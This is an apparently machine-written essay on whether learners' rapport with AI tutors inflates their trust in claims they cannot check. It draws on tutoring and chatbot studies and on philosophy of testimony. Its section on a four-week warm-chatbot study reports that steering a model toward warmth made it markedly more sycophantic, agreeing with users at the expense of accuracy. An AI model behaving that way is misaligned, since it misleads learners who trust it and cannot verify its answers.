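# How rapport with an AI tutor affects learners' trust in claims they cannot check

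## The question, and the argument that rapport inflates trust

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches by conversation. Most current ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns to compose replies by training on a vast body of text. The tutor explains, sets problems, answers at any hour and repeats a point as often as the learner likes. Over weeks of lessons, some learners may come to feel a bond with it, which researchers call rapport. It is an open question whether rapport leads learners to believe the tutor more than they should, and the question is pressing when they cannot check what it tells them.

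### One learner, three questions

Suppose a learner has had forty hours of good physics lessons from an AI tutor. The tutor was friendly and patient, and its answers matched her textbook whenever she checked. One evening she asks it three questions.

A learner asks the tutor whether a heavier pendulum swings more slowly, and the tutor says no. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier weight, but the weight is also harder to move in the same proportion, so the mass cancels. For small swings the period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A one-metre pendulum takes about two seconds to swing over and back, whether the weight is a steel nut or a glass marble. She can time both with a stopwatch and would catch a wrong answer in five minutes.

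Next she asks whether quantum computers are exponentially faster than ordinary ones at yes-or-no questions about random data. The answer is again no, and specialists have known it for about a month. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had found the proof. If a quantum algorithm answers such a question by reading its input T times, an ordinary algorithm can answer it on most inputs with at most some fixed power of T reads. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has verified the argument. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) have since explained it for human readers in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, which contains more than 25 pages of specialist mathematics.

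Our learner cannot follow those pages. Aaronson (2026), one of the two people who posed the problem, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he did not yet understand the proof either, but believed it because of the Lean certificate and the experts who had gone over it. So believing what one cannot check is not a failing in itself. But Aaronson also complains about a post on X, sent to 137,000 followers, that took the theorem to mean that quantum computers have no advantage in general. The theorem rules out one kind of speed-up, which he and his co-author never expected to exist. A tutor could state the theorem correctly and then add the same misreading, and the learner would have no way to tell where the mathematics stopped.

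Her last question is whether dark energy is weakening. Dark energy is what physicists call whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion, and in the standard model of cosmology its density never changes. In March 2025 the team behind DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies, published an analysis in which changing dark energy fit three years of data better than constant dark energy did.

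The evidence has shifted since then. The preference was 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars astronomers combined with DESI's map and the afterglow of the Big Bang. (Sigma measures how far a result lies from what chance would give, and physicists usually want five before claiming a discovery.) Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, merged two of the catalogues into one of 2,884 supernovae and got 3.3 sigma, a result that would occur by chance about one time in a thousand if dark energy is constant. The same data gave only a weak preference under a different statistical method, which penalizes a theory for its extra adjustable numbers. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found no significant preference in DESI's data alone. A more precise DESI measurement in July moved part of the evidence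 back toward the standard model, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026).

Specialists disagree strongly. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by the result. George Efstathiou of the University of Cambridge told him that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and that he is more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong. A separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, has released final results that do not quite fit the leading theory either, as Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports. DESI has now finished its map, and the team will test the hint on the full data, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*. In December 2026, a good answer to her question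 is roughly "perhaps". The evidence leans that way at around three sigma, but it varies with the choice of data and method, and the best test has yet to be done.

The theorem and the dark energy answer look much the same to her, because both are written in fluent, friendly prose and she can't test either. She could look up dark energy and learn that cosmologists disagree, but not which of them is right. Yet she should believe the theorem almost fully and put much less trust in a flat yes or no about dark energy.

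### Who learns from AI tutors

Some AI tutors are school products, such as Khanmigo, from the education non-profit Khan Academy, and Goblins, a maths practice site. For *One Click Away*, a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, researchers set Khanmigo to coach pupils without giving them answers. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial run of Goblins with 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona, who could have spoken conversations with a cartoon avatar of their own teacher.

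Far more people learn from general chatbots. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion in October 2026 and announced flashcards and quizzes for its under-18 version. That same month, in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, Chatterjee (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that four out of five teenagers surveyed use chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support. A learner who turns to the same chatbot for both has more than one reason to grow fond of it.

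Although AI tutors are widely used, only 6 percent of the Goblins pupils used the tutor for half an hour a week or more. Half an hour a week comes to 18 hours over a 36-week school year, so a learner with forty hours of use is unusual by the standard of school software. She is more likely to be someone who chose to study and kept at it, probably with a general chatbot. If rapport does inflate belief, motivated learners are therefore the most exposed.

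### Trust, reliance and acceptance

When people talk about "trusting" a tutor, they conflate an attitude, a behaviour and a belief. Trust is the learner's feeling that she can depend on the tutor when she is uncertain. Reliance is what she does, such as copying the tutor's answer into her notes or not looking it up. Acceptance, which is narrower than either, is coming to believe a claim because the tutor made it.

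In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, for an hour or more each, to study their mental models of human and AI sources, meaning their working picture of what each kind of source knows and how it goes wrong. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering, one from a human and one from an AI system. Some explanations were correct and others were seeded with typical misconceptions. The students first saw the pairs without labels, then in two labelled rounds, one with true labels and one with the labels swapped.

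The students trusted human teachers more than AI systems but turned to them less often. They credited teaching assistants with experience and knowledge of the subject, but avoided them for fear of looking stupid. They described AI systems as prone to making things up and poor at mathematics, but used them anyway because a chatbot is available at two in the morning and nobody sees the question. One student who knew that AI makes mistakes admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Pal and colleagues conclude that judgements of competence drive trust, whereas convenience and freedom from embarrassment drive reliance.

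In their introduction, they also raise the possibility of the opposite mismatch, in which a student credits the chatbot with human-like understanding, trusts it, and then relies on it badly, but they did not find this in their study. Eight volunteers from one field cannot show how common either pattern is, and the researchers asked about reliance in interviews without logging anyone's use. Still, the study is enough to rule out inferring what a learner believes from how often she uses a tutor, because she may ask more questions of a patient tutor that never makes her feel judged without believing its answers any more.

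Trust can only be called excessive against a standard. John Lee and Katrina See supplied the usual one in a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, where they called trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. For a tutor, that means trust that rises and falls with how often the tutor is right on that kind of claim. A learner whose trust is right on average, but equally high for pendulums and for dark energy, will doubt the tutor a little too much about pendulums and far too little about dark energy.

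### The argument

The worry about rapport can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Long tutoring builds rapport. Weeks of attentive, good-humoured lessons leave the learner with a felt bond to the tutor.
2. Trust earned on checkable lessons carries over to uncheckable claims. She has seen the tutor's answers on pendulums and circuits come out right, and she uses that track record to judge its answer on dark energy.
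3. Rapport raises acceptance beyond what the track record warrants. Given two tutors with the same answers, the same stated confidence and the same record, she believes the one she feels close to more readily.
4. The tutor is less reliable on uncheckable claims, and warmth may make it worse, since a model that developers train to please may also be quicker to agree.

Therefore learners over-trust the tutor exactly where they can least correct it.

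Some invented numbers can show how much each premise contributes to over-trust. Suppose the tutor is right 95 times in 100 on school physics and 75 times in 100 on unsettled research, and our learner gives its research answers 90 percent credence. She over-trusts those answers by 15 points. Suppose a second learner, with the same lessons and the same track record but a curt tutor, gives them 85 percent. Rapport then accounts for 5 of the 15 points. The other 10 would remain without it, because the second learner also judges the tutor's research answers largely by its school physics answers.

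So the conclusion could be true even if the claim about rapport is false. Premises 2 and 4 are enough to explain over-trust in a learner who feels nothing for her tutor. Better signals of uncertainty would help her, but making the tutor colder would not. Premise 3 makes rapport a cause of over-trust, and premise 1 establishes that the rapport exists.

Premise 4 is weaker than it looks for a different reason. A claim that a learner cannot check may still be easy for the tutor to get right. The theorem is far beyond her, but a tutor that searches the web can find the announcement and repeat it correctly. The tutor is more likely to get dark energy wrong. Training data that ended in mid-2025 would include the 4.2 sigma figure but not the later retreat from it, so a model trained on that data would give a confident, outdated answer unless it searched for newer work.

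No study seems to have combined months of tutoring, a deliberate difference in rapport, and claims the learners could not check. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies able to show cause and effect, up from 20 in its March review, but the best-known trials measure whether students learn. Barshay's *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (2026) reported that adding Khanmigo to Khan Academy practice brought no extra gain in maths. In a University of Maryland experiment she covered in November, 15 of 30 professors were randomly chosen to add an AI assistant to their courses, and their students' engagement and grades suffered. Neither result shows what students came to believe because the tutor said it.

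The evidence therefore has to come from several disciplines. Educational psychology and research on human-computer interaction bear on the first premise, because both have followed how people relate to human and artificial tutors over repeated sessions. The main source on carry-over is human-factors research, which studies how operators adjust their trust in a machine as they watch it succeed and fail. Philosophers who write on testimony also ask when a good record in one subject is a reason to believe someone in another. Evidence on the third premise comes from social psychology, which has long studied whether people believe those they like, and from newer experiments that vary a chatbot's manner and hold its content fixed. Machine learning researchers can test the fourth premise without learners, by putting the same questions to a warm and a plain version of one model and counting the errors.

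## Rapport between learner and tutor, and how it develops over weeks

The first premise of the argument is that long tutoring builds rapport. The everyday meaning of "rapport" is too loose to test because it covers almost any pleasant exchange. Psychologists usually use the definition in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990), which divides rapport into mutual attention, positivity and coordination.

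### What rapport is, and what it resembles

Mutual attention means that each person is absorbed in what the other is saying or doing. Positivity is friendliness and care. Coordination is the sense of being in step, with few awkward pauses or misunderstandings. Strong rapport has all three to some degree, but any of them can occur without the others. Teenage boys about to start a verbal fight pay each other close attention without goodwill. People competing to tell a newcomer a funny story have plenty of goodwill but keep getting in each other's way. Pedestrians on a busy crossing coordinate their steps without taking any interest in one another.

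Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal hold that rapport exists only in the interaction between people and is not a trait of either one. Nobody has shown that a language model takes an interest in a learner, so it is unclear whether she can have rapport with one. Their account allows for it, since they note that a person can display interest and warmth without feeling either, and the partner may still feel rapport. The tutor therefore only has to display interest and warmth for the learner to feel a bond.

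They think coordination is harder to fake, because it depends on taking the other person's perspective. For a tutor, coordination might mean ending an explanation of vectors once the learner understands them, or starting with a diagram because diagrams worked last week. A tutor that keeps no record of earlier lessons would struggle to do either.

They also proposed that positivity matters most early in a relationship and coordination matters most later, while attention matters throughout. Strangers are judging one another, so friendliness counts for a lot and both sides forgive some awkwardness. People who know each other well expect the conversation to run smoothly, and they feel freer to disagree. If this holds for AI tutors, cheerful wording builds rapport mainly in the first week, and by the second month a learner feels rapport mainly because the lessons fit her. Some of the trust that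 comes with this rapport would be earned, since a tutor that reads her mistakes correctly is a better teacher of mechanics, but that skill wouldn't make its claims about dark energy more reliable.

That prediction is a theory about people. Almost all the studies in Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's own statistical review looked at first meetings.

Several other notions are easy to confuse with rapport. Liking is a favourable attitude, and one funny reply can produce it. Familiarity is knowing what to expect, and a learner may know a curt tutor's habits well without feeling any bond. Attachment shows in wanting contact and missing it when it stops, so a learner could be attached to a tutor that no longer seems to understand her. The working alliance, a term from psychotherapy, is the belief that therapist and patient have in each other as a team. Its standard questionnaire, the Working Alliance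 Inventory, has separate scales for their bond, their agreement on tasks and their agreement on goals. Only the bond scale comes close to rapport, because a learner can agree with everything in a tutor's revision plan and still feel nothing for the tutor.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers can measure rapport between two people in a room by counting smiles, nods and forward leans, or by asking judges for an overall impression of a short video clip. Counting works fairly well for attention and positivity. In the best-designed studies that Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal reviewed, such cues correlated at about 0.3 with how favourably the partner felt, a moderate effect. Coordination involves too many small movements to count, so Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal recommend using judges to assess it.

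*Coordinated movement and rapport in teacher-student interactions* shows a good way to check that raters see something real. Its raters watched clips of a teacher and student together, mixed with fake clips that paired the two from different moments of the same session, and saw more synchrony in the real clips. When raters saw more synchrony, teacher and student also reported more rapport, even after the analysis controlled for how friendly each of them looked.

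Most of this is useless for a text chat, where there is no body language to observe. One substitute is language style matching, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two speakers use function words, the small grammatical words that carry little content. The other is to ask the learner. Nearly everything known about rapport with chatbots comes from questionnaires, which rarely measure all three components of rapport. People report whether they felt understood, enjoyed talking to the chatbot or would miss it, and each answer covers part of rapport or a related concept.

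### Relational agents and robot playmates

In 2005, Bickmore and Picard's *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* introduced what they called relational agents, computer systems built to form long-term social and emotional relationships with their users. Their agent, Laura, was an animated exercise adviser that spoke aloud while users picked their replies from a menu. They recruited 101 people for a month of daily sessions of about ten minutes. One group used a version of Laura that made small talk, joked, sympathized and referred back to earlier conversations. Another got the same exercise programme from a Laura without the social behaviour, and a control group had no Laura.

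The sociable version created a stronger bond. It scored 4.51 on the seven-point bond scale after a week, compared with 4.30 for the other version, and 4.64 compared with 4.33 near the end of the month. Given a choice between a plain and a sentimental goodbye in the last session, 69 percent of the sociable group chose the sentimental one, compared with 35 percent of the other group. Three users, all from the sociable group, pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

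The two Laura groups did not differ in how much they exercised or in their scores for agreement on tasks and goals. People with the sociable Laura were more eager to keep working with her, but not significantly more eager to keep using the exercise system.

Bickmore and Picard also concluded that users trusted the sociable Laura more. Their evidence is the bond scale, which measures liking and trust together. Combining the two makes sense for a therapist who wants to know how a relationship is going, but the scale cannot show whether liking Laura caused people to trust her, and it has no questions about whether they believed her advice on walking.

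Education researchers hoped that rapport would help people learn. Some evidence came from human peer tutoring, where Sinha and Cassell had reported that rapport contributes to learning. Designers had also built virtual companions for children, including an on-screen character that took turns with them telling stories about a toy castle. In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) adapted that game for a furry robot controlled by a hidden operator. Seventeen children aged four to six played with it eight times over two months, for 10 to 15 minutes a session.

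Out of 24 target words, the children knew an average of 13.4 before the study and 18.9 after it, although they had already met the words once in the first test. Children who heard stories pitched at their level gained 6.9 words, and those who heard mismatched stories gained 2.5. But this difference is an effect of fitting the story to the child, and only five children were in the mismatched group.

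The case for rapport is weaker. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal measured rapport by language style matching, which was not significantly related to children's scores on the vocabulary test. They did find an indirect link, in that children whose style matched the robot's also borrowed more of its phrases, and children who borrowed more phrases tended to know more words afterwards. But the second of those relationships had a p-value of 0.052, well above the threshold of 0.011 that the researchers had set after correcting for the number of tests. The paper suggests that rapport may help children learn words but doesn't establish that it does.

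The study's findings on how rapport changes over time are more interesting for premise 1. Average rapport hardly changed over the eight sessions, although the researchers had expected it to grow. The children's scores in the first half closely predicted their scores in the second half (a correlation of 0.80). Children who developed rapport with the robot had done so by the first few sessions.

A larger study had more encouraging results. *Kids' relationships and learning with social robots* describes the final experiment of Kory Westlund's doctoral thesis, *Relational AI*, which covers nine studies with 347 children. In this experiment, 49 children each met a robot eight times. Half had a relational version, which mirrored their pitch and speaking rate, recalled stories they had shared and personalized new ones. The other half had a robot that was just as friendly and expressive but did none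 of this. Children with the relational robot felt closer to it, told it more about themselves and were more confident that it remembered them. In both groups combined, children who felt closer to the robot learned more words, and the link was stronger with the relational version.

Closeness may not have caused the learning, since a talkative, confident child might both befriend a robot and pick up words quickly. Experiments that change the robot's manner deal with this problem better. *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) tested, with 86 children aged three to eight, the effects of having a robot adapt its speech to the child's and explain that it was bad at hearing. Those behaviours made children more cheerful, more accepting of the robot and more inclined to copy its language.

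Rapport may also keep learners coming back. In *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks observe that children need a new reason to continue once a robot stops being a novelty, and argue that a relationship can provide one. This benefits teaching because few pupils use school tutors for even half an hour a week.

*A toy or a friend?*, which tracked children learning second-language words from a robot tutor, also gives an early hint of the worry about trust. As the lessons went on, the children attributed more cognitive abilities and fewer mechanical properties to the robot, though this was only weakly correlated with how much they learned.

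### Four weeks with a warm chatbot

The best evidence on how a bond with modern AI develops comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample matched the UK census on age, sex and race.

To vary the chatbot's warmth they changed the model from the inside. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers first had several models write thousands of pairs of replies, one reply personal and friendly, the other formal and distant. They then trained a single list of numbers, v, to be added at one layer of a model called Llama-3.1-70B. Adding v made replies of the friendly kind more likely, and subtracting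 it made the distant kind more likely. The steered activations are

A′ = A + λv,

where λ is the dose. Each participant had one of five versions, with λ running from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (warmest). The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, talked about themselves and showed an interest in the user's life. An advantage over simply instructing the model to be warm is that users couldn't undo it. When the researchers simulated users asking the chatbot to change its manner, strongly steered models barely shifted, whereas models that had only been told how to behave changed a great deal.

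Kirk and colleagues also randomly decided whether each person would discuss emotional matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot would have notes on earlier conversations.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown a little bored with the warm versions and partly because they had come to like the cold ones more. Averaged over the month, people rated the warm versions 5.4 points more likeable. They rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, with a difference of 0.2 points and a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

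Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness rose in every group, but it rose faster among those with warm versions, who scored 6 points higher. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. For 23 percent of participants, attachment had grown while liking fell, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one.

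Rapport is different from liking or sadness at parting. The study's nearest measure of it is what Kirk and colleagues call perceived understanding, which combines feeling connected to the AI, feeling understood by it and feeling that it was aware of your thoughts. Warmth raised perceived understanding by 10 points, one of the larger effects in the study. But the score fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster in the warm ones. People had also settled after a week on whether they saw the chatbot as more of a friend or more of a tool. So the study is strong evidence that a warm manner produces something like rapport, and evidence against the idea that rapport simply builds up with more conversations.

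Self-reported reliance was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions, though people did not find them more helpful. This weakly supports the worry about rapport, because the difference is small and only just significant (p = 0.042), and the score averages two quite different statements. One is that the person had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. The other is that they wished they could talk to it about problems between sessions, which sounds more like attachment. The topic of conversation made three times as much difference, with reliance 8.6 points higher among people who discussed emotional matters.

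Steering the model toward warmth changed its tone and also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users at the cost of accuracy. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 percent at a very cold setting to 89 percent at a very warm one, both slightly beyond the range used with participants. Some people may therefore have relied more on the warm chatbot because it agreed with them.

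An ordinary chatbot is already warm enough for these effects to matter. Attachment peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, and the median 2025 model was at 0.28. Giving the chatbot notes on earlier conversations made no difference to how much people liked it, even though they clearly noticed when it had them.

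### Does the bond deepen with time?

Results from other studies of repeated contact differ depending on what the researchers asked. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, had 24 university students talk to a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The software retrieved relevant passages from earlier conversations and began each new conversation by referring to the last one. Of the five things the students rated, only comfort with talking about personal matters grew reliably, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Their sense of familiarity did not grow at all.

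Familiarity often changed sharply between sessions, which the averages don't show. It dropped sharply in 35 of the 202 steps from one session to the next and rose sharply in 34. One student said that after the agent forgot their cat's name and repeated its questions, they stopped trying to build a relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice. This fits Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's idea that people who know each other expect coordination and react badly when it fails. It also suggests that a learner can lose their bond with a tutor in one evening and still continue the lessons.

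Coordination, at least, seems to improve with practice. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion program called PAIR for 14 days. They logged on about as often at the end as at the start, but their opening messages got about 3 percent shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the two weeks. Their ratings of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. The researchers attribute the shorter messages to people having learned how the program responds and no longer needing to spell everything out. Some people may just have become less inclined to write.

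*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these later studies. Over three weeks, most of its 1,364 American participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A control group had no chatbot. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, so the experiment separates the effect of agreement from that of friendliness. Participants felt increasingly understood by both the affirming and the neutral versions, and more steeply so by the affirming one, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

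Kirk and colleagues found the opposite trend in how understood participants felt. Their participants had more sessions, answered weekly instead of after every conversation, and in half the cases talked about policy, so we can't tell which difference matters. For now, premise 1 needs weaker wording. People quickly form a bond with a warm or agreeable AI, and the bond can last for weeks, but whether it deepens is unsettled.

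In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people with the affirming chatbot became more inclined to turn to it for advice, relative to friends and family, than people with the neutral one. Feeling understood accounted statistically for more than half of this shift. The affirming group also reported stronger intentions to act on what the chatbot told them. Yet they were no more certain of their views than the neutral group, and certainty did not rise over the three weeks. A bond may therefore affect whom a learner asks without affecting how firmly she believes the answer, similar to the gap between trust and reliance that Pal and colleagues found.

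In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) measured these two kinds of trust separately in a small experiment with a robot. Forty people discussed a personal concern with the robot in three rounds of four to five minutes. In each round, the robot interpreted a symbolic card and related it to the person's situation. After each round, participants rated their trust in the robot's competence and their emotional trust, meaning their belief that it cared about them. Trust in competence formed in the first round and barely changed afterwards, while emotional trust rose from 4.51 after the first round to 4.86 after the third.

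If that pattern holds over months of tutoring, the part of the bond that grows should not be what makes her believe a claim about physics. But the two kinds of trust were strongly correlated. Participants whose robot had an expressive face and a supportive manner also rated its competence slightly higher (4.63 against 4.30), although both robots had the same knowledge and gave the same readings. That difference could easily be chance in a sample of 40 (p = 0.087). If it is real, it is the kind of spillover that premise 3 requires. Everything also took place within an hour, which is very little time to see trust develop.

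The other studies were also short compared with forty hours of lessons. Bickmore and Picard's users spent about five hours with Laura. A participant who never missed a day with Kirk and colleagues' chatbot spent at most three hours and twenty minutes with it, and Sumida and colleagues' students spent less than one hour. Apart from the children's language games, hardly any of this contact was tutoring. People talked about their health, relationships and worries, and feeling understood is a large part of the purpose of such conversations. A physics learner may bond with a tutor more slowly, or for different reasons, such as the tutor helping them finally understand torque.

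None of these researchers tested whether people believed an uncheckable claim because the AI had made it. Kirk and colleagues came closest. After a month, people with warm versions were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious, which no participant could check. A single conversation had no such effect. But the warm versions had expressed feelings and described experiences all month, so the different evidence these people saw, and not only their stronger bond, may explain the result. Ning and colleagues' robot made the same uncheckable claims to everyone about what divination cards meant, but they asked participants how much they trusted the robot and the cards, not whether they believed the readings.

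## What makes a claim uncheckable, and how often learners catch a tutor's errors

Rapport can do the most damage when a learner cannot check what the tutor tells her. Claims go unchecked for different reasons, and what she can do depends on the reason.

A learner often could check a claim but doesn't bother. On most evenings she will take the tutor's word about a pendulum, because timing a steel nut on a string is dull and the tutor was right last time. If the answer is wrong, it misleads her as much as one she couldn't test.

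The quantum theorem is settled, but the learner would need years of training to check the proof herself. She can still find out today whether specialists accept it.

Specialists still disagree about the dark energy question, so more training would not settle it for the learner. She can check only whether the tutor describes their dispute fairly.

Some claims can be checked only after an event or an experiment. If the tutor predicts that DESI's finished map will strengthen the case that dark energy is weakening, nobody can check the prediction until the team has analysed the data. This category overlaps with the disputed claims, since settling the dark energy question also requires more data. But a learner who writes down a prediction will eventually be able to mark it right or wrong.

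### Uncheckable for whom, and when

A claim can move between these categories over time. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Goldman calls a statement esoteric for a person who cannot find out whether it is true and exoteric for a person who can, so the same statement can be either, depending on who is judging it and when. Whether a claim is uncheckable likewise depends on the person and the time.

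Goldman also distinguishes statements a novice does not understand from statements she understands but cannot assess. A good tutor can help her understand what the quantum theorem means without making her better able to tell whether it is true. This is easy to overlook, because finally understanding a claim feels a lot like finding out that it is right.

OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is a hard case for any such scheme. The conjecture concerns the four-dimensional sphere, the four-dimensional analogue of the surface of a ball. Two spaces are topologically the same if some one-to-one matching of their points is continuous in both directions, and smoothly the same if some matching is smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function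 y = x³, which is smooth, although its inverse, the cube root, is not, because its graph is infinitely steep at zero. According to the conjecture, every smooth space that is topologically a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly one. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved this false by constructing an exotic sphere, which is topologically a four-dimensional sphere but not smoothly one. Lean has checked the proof.

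Few people can follow the argument. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) counted 327,902 lines of Lean code in 1,931 files. Yet with a good enough computer, our learner could run Lean on those files and see whether it accepts the proof, even if she knows no topology. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what topologists mean by the conjecture, so somebody has to read it and compare. The auditors did this for the final theorem and found that it negates a version of the conjecture adapted from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean.

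OpenAI's papers also argue that infinitely many exotic four-dimensional spheres exist, but Lean has checked only that there is at least one. The papers contain another proof of the main result, by a different method, which has no Lean version yet. Morrison (2026), who helped define the objects this method uses, was delighted by the proof but joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense". If a tutor told a learner that an exotic sphere exists and then that there are infinitely many, she would hear no change of tone, even though Lean has checked only the first claim and specialists have only begun to read the argument for the second.

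Timing matters in mathematics too. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. Three withdrawals out of 372 is not many, and Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. But a learner who heard about one of the three on the first day would have had to ask again to find out that it had been withdrawn.

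In September 2026, Anthropic reported an enzyme system similar to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. The enzyme system's function was still unknown in October. A tutor that told a learner what it does would have been guessing, and no specialist could have confirmed or refuted the guess without new experiments. The right answer then was that nobody knew, which the learner could have checked by reading the news.

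### Why believing without evidence can be rational

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that believing claims like these on someone else's word is often the most rational course. Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim and a layperson has none. Hardwig holds that if the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe the claim, then the layperson has good reasons to believe it too. The layperson's evidence is about the expert, namely that the expert has done the inquiry the claim requires.

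B may not have done the inquiry or ever be able to do it, and she may be unable to judge A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig puts himself in that position about relativity, after a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus". He thinks such beliefs are still rational. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each person could verify a smaller share of what was known. Nobody has time to investigate more than a few subjects properly, so people who tried to think for themselves about everything would end up with many crude, untested opinions.

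Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many authors on a paper like that will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

Hardwig allows B to refuse to defer if she has reason to think that A is dishonest or has a stake in the answer. If the experts disagree and B cannot tell which are better, he says she should suspend belief where possible. On the dark energy question, then, our learner should not accept a flat yes or no from anyone, including a tutor she likes.

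The tutor is also not quite A. It has not mapped any galaxies and mostly reports what others have found. The learner therefore needs a longer chain, in which she has good reasons to believe that the tutor is right about what the experts have good reasons to believe. Hardwig accepts such chains as long as they end with someone who has the evidence. The chain for a new machine-made theorem may not end that way. When Aaronson (2026) discussed the 372 October papers in *The Mathocalypse*, he described mathematicians understanding all the papers' ideas as a future possibility. For the Poincaré result, the chain may currently end with Lean, which has no understanding of topology. That seems good enough, because a successful check is itself evidence that the theorem is true.

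### What a learner with one tutor has to go on

Goldman thought Hardwig made laypeople seem more helpless than they are. Even if they can't judge an expert's reasons, they can still find out a good deal about the expert. For example, if you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while a man nearby describes the passing traffic, you have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. A tutor with old training data and no web search is in much the same position as the blindfolded man when it describes the latest DESI results.

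Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and past record. A learner with only one tutor has no rival expert to compare it with, which makes most of this evidence weaker.

The learner can seldom assess arguments directly, but Goldman thinks she can learn something from watching a debate. If one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, she may reasonably infer that the first side knows more. A single tutor gives her no such debate to watch. She can ask it to argue both sides of the dark energy question, but then the same program determines how strong each side sounds. Goldman is warier of treating quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, since a well-coached witness can give them too. A chatbot's replies are quick and smooth whether they are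 right or wrong, so its fluency is not evidence that it is right.

Agreement from others is worth less than it seems if the others are not independent, and Goldman shows why with some probability theory. Let X(H) mean that expert X believes a hypothesis H. Learning this should multiply the learner's odds on H by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H),

which is how much likelier X is to believe H if it is true than if it is false. If another expert, Y, agrees, she should multiply the odds again, by

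P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H).

When Y would echo X just as readily if X were wrong, this last ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing.

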